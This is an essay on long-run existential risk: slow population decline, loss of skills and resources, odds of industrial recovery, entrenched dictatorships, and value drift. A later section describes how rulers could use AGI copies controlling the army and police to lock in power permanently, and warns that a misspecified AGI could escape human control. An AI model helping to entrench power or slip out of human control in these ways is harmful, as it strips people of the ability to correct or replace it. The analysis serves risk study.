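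jefftk (2023), in *Perpetually Declining Population?*, summarises their projection. In 300 to 600 years, fewer than ten million babies would be born each year and about 560 million people would be alive. A minor disaster might then be enough to finish humanity off, in which case most of the people who will ever live may already have died. The arithmetic is sound as far as it goes. With 1.66 children per woman, the recent American figure, each generation is about 79% as large as the one before. Eight billion people become 560 million in a little over 11 generations, or about 340 years.

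The argument that a decline to 560 million people would lead to extinction is much weaker. The human population was smaller than that for nearly all of history. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when a catastrophe leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. A disaster would have to kill 99.999% of eight billion people to leave 80,000, and it would still have to kill 99.986% of 560 million.

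Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If eight million people were scattered in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million, it would be 92%. The calculation treats each group's fate as independent, so extinction would be more likely than this if a lasting change in the climate or a disease reached everyone. A population that has shrunk slowly might also be less scattered, because its last members could have gathered in a few large cities.

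Spears and Geruso developed their case in *After the Spike* (2025). In an interview with Life & Letters (2025), they described it as a call to think harder about what kind of future to build, without demanding large families or proposing particular policies. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf objects that they dismiss the possibility that later generations will want something different, and calls the result "sloppy futurism".

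Karpf is right that a projection over three centuries is a guess about what people not yet born will want. His objection also applies to whether depopulation is permanent, because low birth rates, like the invented civilization's one-percent decline, reflect a choice that each generation could make differently. Depopulation becomes a permanent loss only if something else also happens, such as a disaster while the population is small or the disappearance of skills that a small population can't maintain.

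### Skills that need a crowd

The best-known theory of how a small population loses skills comes from Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose that everyone learning to make a fishing net copies the best net-maker they know. Most of them do worse than their teacher, since nets are hard to make. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of those becomes the teacher of the next generation. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. If a is the typical loss in copying and b is how widely the learners' results vary, the average skill of N learners changes in each generation by

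Δz = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative, so the number of learners has to exceed

N* = e<sup>a/b − 0.577</sup>

An easy skill, with a five times as large as b, needs only about 83 learners. A skill with a 7.5 times b needs about 1,015, and one with a ten times b needs more than 12,000. Each of a society's thousands of skills has its own sharp threshold, N*. As the population shrinks, the hardest skills should begin to decay first while the easy ones go on improving.

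Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they found about 4,000 people with the simplest technology of any known society, a toolkit of about 24 items. Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. At Rocky Cape, people 7,000 years ago left one bone tool for every three stone ones. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and soon afterwards bone tools vanished. Tasmanians had probably also lost the ability to make warm clothing. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for simpler skills. Allowing for children, old people and the division of work between men and women, Henrich estimated that about 800 people were learning any one skill. A skill that needed 1,015 learners would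 have improved while the island was part of a larger network and decayed after the sea rose.

Archaeologists have disputed almost every part of this account. Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their tasks, and that people drop a skill more often because they change how they get food than because they lack experts to copy. Henrich replied, and Read answered in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that models of this kind plainly contradict the data on hunter-gatherers.

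Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, challenged both the model and the evidence. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end to a point. The Tasmanians went on making baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make, though Henrich had described the canoes as crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming. Vaesen and colleagues also deny that people in small societies copy the best expert. Most studies find that children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where they learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones.

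Henrich had anticipated part of this. In his equations, if only some people copy the best expert and the rest copy their parents, skills change more slowly but N* stays the same. This result holds only if copying parents causes no loss on average, which seems a generous assumption, and if at least some people copy the best expert.

The broader evidence for the theory is also weak. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for how complex a society's technology was. Two found an effect of population, one in 10 groups of fisher-farmers in Oceania and the other in 45 small food-producing societies. The other six did not, and most linked complexity to environmental risk instead. Neither of the two favourable studies controlled for specialisation, which lets people learn a few hard skills well and is more common in large societies.

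The Tasmanian case is therefore too weak to show how many people an industrial civilization needs. Specialisation may still make modern skills vulnerable. Only a small fraction of the world's people can design a turbine or run a chip factory, and such industries also need customers, suppliers and schools. A shrinking population could become too small to support them long before it became too small to pass on net-making. This argument doesn't depend on a formula for N*, but none of these models gives the population size below which such industries would fail.

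### Hoyle's one chance

The astronomer Fred Hoyle made the classic argument that industry, once lost, could not return. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), he wrote that humanity had used up, or soon would, the coal, oil and rich ores that a species needs to develop advanced technology from primitive conditions. He concluded that each planet gets only one chance, because nobody, however intelligent, could do it again without those resources.

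Metals are the weakest part of the argument. Mining doesn't destroy iron or copper, and much of what people have dug up now lies in cities in a purer form than any ore. Rodriguez, in a separate draft on whether survivors could rebuild industry, expects them to melt down scrap long before they have to build blast furnaces. Other materials, such as sulphur, would be harder to get. Sulphur is essential for making fertiliser and many other chemicals, and most of what lay in easily reached volcanic deposits has gone. Survivors could still get it by roasting pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew enough chemistry.

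Hoyle's argument is stronger for coal, because burning coal destroys it. In response, Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Survivors could also use charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and is made from wood that grows back, and they could drive generators with wind and water. She concludes that there is enough energy for one more industrial revolution, or perhaps a few, but she is much less sure about a civilization that collapses many times.

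The mine is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because its output depends on enormous machines that survivors wouldn't have, and it is far from most of the places where they might live. Charcoal requires a lot of forest, and the same land might be needed to grow food. These are good reasons to expect a second industrial revolution to be slower, smaller or confined to fewer regions, but they don't show that it would be impossible, since no single fuel has to do everything coal once did.

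In a slow decline, unlike a sudden collapse, people would go on burning coal. If they burned it in proportion to their capacity, and capacity fell by 1% a year, they would eventually use as much as 100 years of burning at the original rate. They would also mine the easiest seams first, so whoever tried to rebuild would have less coal within easy reach than the survivors of a disaster tomorrow.

### What books and ruins can teach

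Rebuilders would have one great advantage over the people who industrialised first, because they would know it could be done. Rodriguez, drawing on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, describes how each recovered technique could lead to the next. A rough kiln of wood-fired bricks makes better bricks, which make a better kiln. Heating wood in a sealed chamber gives charcoal, solvents and pitch. A coil of wire and a magnet are enough to generate electricity. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators. Hygienic habits such as keeping latrines away from drinking water would save many lives even without modern medicine.

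Most of this knowledge is in books. There are 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, privately asked his chief librarian about microfilming the records of civilization and burying perhaps ten copies in different parts of the country. The librarian drew up a plan to film 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because enough books would probably survive in university towns that nobody would bomb.

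Ruins and surviving examples aren't always enough for people to recover a lost skill. Builders largely lost the ability to make concrete after the fall of Rome and didn't regain it until 1824, though the Pantheon was still standing. People on the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Rodriguez replies that neither group had a library to consult. She accepts that books are a poor way to pass on tacit skills, such as a surgeon's, and that a small population might keep losing such skills until it grew.

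The possibility she takes most seriously is what she calls a food productivity trap. People who know little about farming can feed only a small population. A small population has few new ideas, and nobody will risk next year's harvest to test one. Such traps probably slowed humanity in the past. She thinks survivors would escape if they had even basic books on crop rotation and fertiliser.

All of this assumes a sudden disaster, after which people find full shops, working engines and recently printed manuals. A slow decline would leave less. By year 500 of the one-percent decline, wooden buildings would have rotted and much of the reinforced concrete would have failed, though some iron and steel might survive. Books would survive only where the air was dry or somebody had kept copying them. But people in a slow decline would have centuries to copy them, unlike the victims of a nuclear war.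 Whether a slow decline destroys more knowledge than a sudden one depends mostly on whether each generation still thinks the old manuals are worth keeping.

### The odds of rebuilding

Rodriguez turned these considerations into a numerical estimate, starting with how long each step took the first time. Farming arose independently in several regions soon after the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago, so she expects people to rediscover it quickly in any suitable climate. Industrialisation happened only once, which is too little evidence to settle how likely it was. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China might have managed it, and others think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Her central estimate is that industry takes 10,000 years on average to appear after farming, and her pessimistic estimate is 90,000.

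She then adjusted for what survivors would inherit. She estimated that books would make recovery 1.1 to 2 times as fast, and that better health and faster population growth would speed it up by another factor of 1.1 to 3. Surviving institutions and habits of thought, such as the scientific method, would make it 5 to 10 times as fast. The balance of leftover goods against lost resources could slow it by half or speed it up by half, and hostility to technology might slow it slightly. Multiplied together, these figures make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years on the central estimate and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one.

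The largest multiplier, for institutions, has the least support. Rodriguez calls her view of institutions "very speculative", and without that multiplier the range falls to between about half and nine times the original speed. There is little reason to expect that speedup in a civilization that has declined for centuries because its institutions stopped working.

The last step compares the wait with the chance of extinction from natural causes. If recovery takes T years on average, natural extinction takes E years on average, and each is equally likely to come in any year, the chance that recovery comes first is

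P = E/(E + T)

This formula reproduces her results. E is about 870,000 years when estimated from how long the genus Homo has survived. The alternative of 14,000 years is a deliberately pessimistic limit, and the true risk is almost certainly lower.

| Average wait for industry to return | Chance of recovery if E is 870,000 years | Chance of recovery if E is 14,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% |
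| 3,300 years | 99.6% | 81% |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 58% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 32% |
| 300,000 years | 74% | 4.5% |

Rodriguez finished the draft in April 2020 and posted it more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme climate change. Her work drew on research by Dartnell and Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. William MacAskill, who advised her, also judged recovery likely in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he thought it might take centuries. He saw the loss of easily reached fossil fuels as one of the main threats to recovery, and cited this as another reason to leave coal in the ground.

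These optimists share much of their evidence and advice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The formula also assumes part of its conclusion, because it treats recovery as equally likely every year and preventable only by extinction. Anything that reduced the yearly chance of recovery to zero would also make P zero, however long humanity survived.

### Delays that can become permanent

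By that standard, most of the obstacles only delay recovery. Scarce coal makes each step slower and more expensive. Lost skills have to be relearned from books or by trial and error, and a small population can grow until it has enough specialists. Even if all this added 10,000 years to the recovery, humanity would probably still recover before it died out, and on Bostrom's view of permanence the decline would be only a setback.

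A changed climate comes closest to preventing recovery. Rodriguez worries that warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to their present level. If people could not farm productively for 200,000 years, their chance of surviving that long would be about 79% with E at 870,000 years and almost zero with E at 14,000 years. Warming on that scale would delay recovery for a known reason, but people could go extinct before the delay ended.

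Low birth rates are harder to classify, because every estimate of recovery depends on population growth. Rodriguez assumes that survivors' numbers will grow once they have food and basic medicine. One reader of her draft doubted this, since people now have too few children to replace themselves even when they have plenty of both. If those habits outlasted the decline, the population might never become large enough to support specialists, and both the Tasmanian problem and the food trap could return. No physical barrier would prevent recovery. Any generation could end the decline by having larger families, so it would be permanent only if something kept every generation from wanting them.

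## Power that entrenches itself

A government that nobody can remove, or an institution that has become too expensive to replace, might stop every later generation from reversing a decline. People who hold power can also use it to get more, so the obstacle can keep growing. Economists first worked out how such self-reinforcing processes behave by studying technologies such as typewriters.

### How an early lead becomes hard to undo

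Suppose cars have just arrived on an island and drivers may use either side of the road. Once more drivers happen to use one side, that side becomes safer, and soon everyone drives on it. A dog running into the road on the first day could determine which side they end up using. The economist Arthur (1983) used this example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* to introduce increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it.

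In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose one at a time, in random order, and keep what they choose. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Their payoffs also depend on n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub>, the numbers who have already chosen each technology:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a<sub>R</sub> + r n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>R</sub> + r n<sub>B</sub> |
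| Type S | a<sub>S</sub> + s n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>S</sub> + s n<sub>B</sub> |

An R-type chooses B instead of A once B's lead exceeds (a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>)/r, and an S-type chooses A instead of B once A's lead exceeds (b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>)/s. Until then, the lead wanders randomly, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Afterwards both types choose the leader, so its lead only grows. One technology is certain to take over eventually, but nobody can predict which without knowing the order in which people will choose, and the winner needn't be the better technology.

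Suppose each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the payoff, and each type's natural preference is worth 2. A technology takes over once it leads by 20, which takes 400 adopters on average. If A takes over, a government that prefers B can still pay people to choose it. A subsidy of 10 per adopter attracts both types as long as A's lead is below 80, and the government can stop paying once B is 20 ahead. When A's lead is between 80 and 120, the subsidy attracts only S-types, who naturally prefer B, so the lead wanders again and either technology could win. Above 120, the subsidy attracts nobody. A government that wants at least an even chance of success must act before the lead passes 100, which A reaches 80 adopters after it takes over. With a subsidy of 20, the government could wait until the lead reached 200.

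Arthur draws a similar lesson for policy, that small subsidies do nothing for a technology that has already lost, while large ones can displace the winner. His best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop the typewriter's type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, schools taught it and other manufacturers copied it, so it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Petrol cars gained a decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Arthur thinks steam might well have turned out better with equal development.

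A lead like this isn't always secure. In the model, two technologies can share the market if extra adopters eventually stop adding to the payoff.

### From typewriters to institutions

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applied these ideas to government. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Pierson uses the term more narrowly, for processes in which each step along a path makes that path harder to leave.

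He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls jumps from 50% to 67%. The thousandth draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The final share could be almost anything, but it depends mostly on the first few draws.

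Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such processes. Much of it is collective, so one person gains little by leaving an arrangement that everyone else still follows. Formal institutions are hard to change. Political results are also hard to interpret, so a bad policy can survive because nobody can prove it failed. Above all, people in authority can use it to increase their advantage. A ruling party can often forbid the equivalent of the subsidy for B, which the adopters of A in Arthur's model can't do.

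None of this makes reform impossible. Pierson quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who compares path dependence to climbing a tree. A climber usually stays on the branch where she started, but she can clamber across to another, and must if hers dies.

The danger in a slow decline is that people lose the resources to replace bad institutions. Suppose that in year 0 of the one-percent decline, replacing a bad institution would cost a tenth of a year's output. If the cost stayed the same while output fell, it would equal a whole year's output by about year 229. If the cost also rose by 1% a year, as more laws and careers came to depend on the institution, it would reach that level by about year 115. This can happen without any ruler planning it, and even people who badly want reform may be unable to afford it.

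### How dictatorships have ended

Dictators have more reason than most people to entrench themselves, but their regimes haven't lasted long by the standards of existential risk. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for 12, and the Soviet regime lasted 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of such regimes to war, internal resistance, and changes in leaders and values over time. Nobody has yet kept an oppressive regime unchanged for much more than a century.

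In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled data on a much larger set of cases, 280 autocratic regimes. They found that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another, so the fall of a dictator is often not a recovery. If each fall had a 50% chance of leading to another autocracy, a country would go through two autocracies on average before reaching democracy.

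How long a regime lasts depends partly on who runs it. In *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz report that military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones. When one man concentrates power in himself, a military-led regime tends to last longer but a party-led one tends to end sooner. Such concentration also makes his death especially likely to cause a crisis. According to *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, regular multiparty elections can strengthen a ruling party's bargaining position against the dictator. Dictators have faced a trade-off, because a strong party can help the regime outlive them but also limits what they can do.

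Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, found strong evidence that regime changes of every kind are more likely during economic downturns. A civilization in steady decline might therefore change its rulers often without ever getting a government that could reverse the decline.

This record gives little support to the idea of a permanent dictatorship. A regime with a constant 2% chance of falling each year would last 50 years on average and would have about a one in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%. Anyone who expects a dictatorship to last for millennia needs to explain what could reduce the risk that much.

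### Succession and outside rivals

Totalitarian governments try to remake human nature, with an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. In *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter for a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. A regime can therefore become much milder without losing power, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin.

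In extracts he posted at Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these totalitarian regimes ended early by accident or because of some inherent weakness. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's, but Stalin and Mao died in power, and their successors softened or reformed what they inherited. Caplan concludes that long-lasting rule depends on succession. He argues that totalitarian states need contact with freer countries to avoid falling behind, but that this contact exposes future leaders to influences that weaken their commitment. He therefore worries most about technology that would solve the succession problem, and about moves towards a world government, which would have no outside rivals.

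In a later post at Econlib (2009), Caplan argues that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have kept Soviet communism going forever if Gorbachev hadn't attempted reform. But a system that depends this much on one successor is fragile. If a regime changed leaders every ten years and each new leader had a 10% chance of being another Gorbachev, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten changes of leader.

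In a passage he quoted at Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5% a century. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence that either is right, since both are guesses and 80,000 Hours drew on Caplan's work.

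### Institutions that keep their original goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case that technology could solve the succession problem, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). William MacAskill summarises it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Suppose a dominant world power wants to preserve a constitution forever. It could do so in four steps:

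1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give this AGI control of the army and police, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI when its meaning is in dispute.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the versions in use still have the same goals.

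MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever judges disagree about the US constitution. Unlike a human successor, who may have doubts or ambitions of his own, a stored copy can stay exactly the same.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterwards. In particular, far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability. The feature doesn't have to stay constant. A world that settles into an endless cycle of boom and bust could be locked in, as could a dictatorship whose ruler could give up power but never will.

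Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. Economists often use the word more narrowly, to mean being stuck with something worse than the alternatives, as an article at FindLaw explains.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill admits that no bright line separates lock-in from other path dependence, because nothing fixes what counts as "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction. For example, when Pierson's urn holds ten balls, half of them red, the final share of red will probably be between 21% and 79%. When it holds a thousand, again half red, the likely range is 47% to 53%. The uncertainty has clearly shrunk, but no single draw locked in the result. MacAskill therefore prefers to ask how much the uncertainty will shrink. He guesses that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century.

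### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill concludes that the point of no return might come well before the tools for permanent control exist. If the leaders of a world government can make themselves secure for only ten years, they could spend those years finding ways to stay for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. They would never need a method that works forever. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in a piece Forethought published in August 2025.

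Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one term to the next. The table shows a regime's chance of survival under different assumptions. Except in the first row, each term is twice as long as the one before, so five terms last 310 years and ten last 10,230.

| Risk of losing power | After 310 years | After 10,230 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every ten years | 4% | almost 0 | 0 |
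| 10% every term | 59% | 35% | 0 |
| 10% in the first term, then halving | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| 30% in the first term, then halving | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| 10% in the first term, then halving, but never below 1% | 81% | 78% | 0 |

With a constant 10% risk per term, survival tends to zero, but very slowly, because the terms keep getting longer. About 17% of such regimes would still be in power after a million years. If the risk halves each term instead, the chance of lasting forever is

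0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The risk also has to shrink fast enough. If it were 10% divided by the number of the term, so 10% in the first, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third and so on, every regime would still fall eventually.

In the halving case, the chance that the regime will ever fall is 19% at the start, just under 10% once it has survived ten years, and about 5% after 30 years. If these figures already allow for the best resistance anyone could offer, opponents who consider anything below 10% hopeless would reach their point of no return after ten years, when the rulers might have nothing more advanced than good surveillance and a loyal army.

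The assumption behind that date is demanding. To halve the risk while doubling the length of the term, a regime has to cut its yearly risk to a quarter each time. The yearly risk would start at about 1% and fall to about one in 1.6 million by the eighth term, which begins in year 1,270. Rodriguez's estimate that humanity would survive natural dangers for about 870,000 years implies a yearly extinction risk of about one in 870,000, which is already higher. So no regime could last forever, but one that ends only when humanity does has still prevented any recovery. The risks that matter are those that could remove the rulers and leave people alive to rebuild.

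### Would the risk really keep falling?

History seems to be strong evidence against the idea, since nearly every arrangement of power has eventually broken down. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows only that past change needn't continue. A roulette ball stops because of friction, so the argument depends on finding something in politics that has the same effect. MacAskill suggests that technology could do this by letting rulers live indefinitely, choose the values of the next generation and foresee threats. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, no new invention would upset the balance of power.

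These are serious possibilities, but nobody has tested whether they would work together for centuries. Holden Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century ever, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists lock-in as a weak point of his own case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

New technology would make the biggest difference to succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of himself, and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies. The dictator would then no longer need a party to continue his rule after his death, so he would not have to choose between a strong party and the freedom to act as he liked. A regime could also stay in power with almost no police if it could design its citizens to approve of it.

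Outside rivals are a better reason for doubt. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI-run institutions had conflicting values. Natural selection might operate among them, leaving the future no more settled than the course of evolution. MacAskill's argument allows for rivals, provided defence remains much easier than attack or AGIs enforce treaties between them. But he notes that every past advantage for defenders, from castles to trenches, was temporary. Each power has to keep up with its rivals, so a method of control that slows it down puts it at risk.

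A single world government would avoid this problem, but it would also have no external enemy. A commenter on Caplan's Econlib post argued that would-be despots need one to justify extraordinary powers. Another pointed to ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years without much outside pressure to change. Egypt is weak evidence for permanence, since its dynasties rose and fell many times, but it does suggest that isolation helps a state last.

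MacAskill expects advanced AI to improve forecasting, which could reduce mistakes. But the most important mistake might come at the start, when the rulers specify the AGI's goals. Stored copies protect those goals from later changes, so they would also preserve a badly specified one. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a complex constitution as its goal and be sure that it has understood. If the attempt failed, the rulers might lose control to a system that nobody intended, and that loss could be as permanent as the regime they wanted.

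All of these methods also need a working industrial economy. By year 200, the civilization losing one percent a year may no longer be able to make the chips, power stations and robots that an AGI-run state would need. A ruler could preserve a constitution for thousands of years only by preserving the industry needed to enforce it, which would mean stopping at least part of the decline. Escape velocity is therefore a greater danger to a rich civilization with bad rulers than to a poor one that is falling apart. The poor one is more likely to be trapped by the rising cost of replacing its institutions, and a regime could make this worse by blocking reform during the few decades when people could still afford it.

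## Drifting values and the gradual loss of human influence

A civilization can lose its future even without a dictator. People's values might change until nobody cares about what has been lost, or people might hand over so many decisions that they can no longer change course. Each step could seem reasonable to the people taking it, as each turn of the dial did to the self-torturer.

### What competition may select against

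In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that competition alone could do this. He criticised the view that evolution will keep producing worthwhile lives because it has so far. His examples involve "uploads", people who have copied their minds onto computers and can make further copies of themselves almost instantly.

Uploads might save effort by hiring specialised software modules, first to do arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to run their lives. Bostrom compares those who go on doing everything themselves to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans. More efficient rivals would outcompete them, perhaps until the economy was full of brilliant machinery and nobody in it was conscious. Alternatively, the winners might be conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work. The argument runs as follows:

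1. People enjoy friendship, music and jokes because those tastes suited the conditions in which their ancestors lived.
2. The same tastes may be a handicap once people can copy and redesign minds.
3. If so, agents without them will gain more resources and make more copies of themselves.
4. Agents who keep them will die out, suppress them to stay competitive, or control an ever smaller share of the world.

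Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome, because he sees no strong reason to accept or reject step 2. He doubts one hope for avoiding it, which is that useless pleasures will survive as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail. He thinks an auditor could check an upload's abilities with fewer resources, much as lenders today ask for bank statements and ignore expensive watches.

The fourth step can happen without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose the hobbyists own 99% of the world's wealth and increase it by 1% a year, while their single-minded rivals increase theirs by 2%. The hobbyists' share falls to 50% after about 466 years and to 1% after about 933. But by year 466 they are about 100 times as rich as at the start. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rivals would be using up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

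He argues that a free market wouldn't protect the hobbyists, because their rivals might rob them or lobby for unfair laws, and the hobbyists' own values might change. Even if everyone wanted worthwhile lives to continue, each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so most people would leave the expense to others.

Banning the rivals would be impractical, since some people alive today would probably make the same choices if they could. Bostrom therefore suggests changing what counts as fit, for example by taxing the rivals and subsidising the hobbyists. In the example above, a yearly tax of 0.5% on the rivals' wealth, paid to the hobbyists, would keep the shares level once each side owned half. When the hobbyists owned only 1%, a tax of 0.01% would be enough. The required tax falls as the hobbyists' share shrinks, but people who own 1% of the world may be unable to make anyone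 pay it. If so, their point of no return comes when they lose the power to set taxes, no matter how many of them are still alive.

The tax would also have to apply everywhere, because a country that taxed its most productive agents would fall behind one that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could stop the process. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. He admits that creating one might raise the risk of permanent oppression.

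### Cultures with too little competition

The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry. In *Our Big Oops* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that humanity owes its success to competition between cultures, which has now almost stopped. He compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver corrects its course quickly enough. These corrections once came from war, famine and disease, which destroyed cultures with harmful customs and let their neighbours take over the land.

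Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. Hanson thinks they have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one worldwide elite culture. Peace and wealth keep bad customs from destroying the societies that adopt them, while activists change customs faster than ever. Competition still works well for things that individuals and firms can vary on their own, such as technology, but Hanson expects trouble with norms that everyone has to share. His clearest example is low birth rates.

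Hanson expects that, if current trends continue, the world's population and economy will shrink and innovation will stop. Small religious groups with large families would then take over, grow rich and peaceful, and begin to drift too. This cycle of decline and recovery would be an existential catastrophe only if one of the declines were final. A reader at Overcoming Bias objected that such a cycle should have left ruins of earlier technological civilizations. The objection is weak because the conditions Hanson blames are new, but that also means he has no past case to show that a worldwide culture drifts as he expects.

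Bostrom fears that competition will be too strong, while Hanson fears that it is already too weak. Both could be right, since firms and software may compete fiercely while cultures hardly compete at all, but their remedies conflict. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson describes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or competition among many groups could eventually settle on whichever values are fittest. He warns that a central power strong enough to prevent the second might bring about the first, and much sooner.

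This warning is most convincing when the decline is slow. A population of uploads might double in days, leaving little time to set up controls once the danger became clear. Among people reproducing at the ordinary rate, the change would take centuries, and a world government could abuse its powers long before then.

### When different values count as a loss

Suppose that by year 300 of the one-percent decline, people have come to prefer village life and wouldn't want a power station even if offered one. Their ancestors would call this a tragedy, but ancestors are unreliable judges of how values change. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *Abstraction Worsens Drift* pointed out that most people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and gay people living openly.

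In a note to his 2004 paper, Bostrom suggests that people who alter their own minds could first give someone they trust the power to reverse the change if it turns out to be one they wouldn't have approved beforehand. This is a sensible precaution for an individual trying out a new mental ability, but a civilization that had given its leaders such a power in 1500 would have lost most of the moral progress since.

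It seems better to ask how the values changed and whether people are still free to change them again. If the villagers have weighed the alternatives and keep schools where their children can learn about power stations, the case for calling their preference a loss is weak. The case is much stronger if they have never heard of the alternatives, as in Ord's "desired dystopias". Bostrom's world of unconscious machinery is easier to judge, because nobody would be left to enjoy it, whatever values the machinery acted on.

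Losing the will to recover is also less final than losing the means. If each generation has a 5% chance of wanting to rebuild, and the means survive, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the next 50 generations will try. The loss of will becomes nearly permanent only if each generation without it makes the next less likely to regain it. If the 5% chance halves with every generation, the chance that anyone ever tries is less than 10%.

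Even if later generations regain the will to reform, they may no longer have the means. In the version of the one-percent decline where slower growth follows from lower capacity, people had to begin reform by year 84. If four generations in a row had no interest in reform, the fifth would be too late, even if it made reform its only priority.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also keep their values and wealth and still lose control of their institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Voting and choosing what to buy are obvious ways to influence these systems. The systems' need for human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers is a less obvious source of influence but may matter more. AI could remove that need without any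 AI system seeking power.

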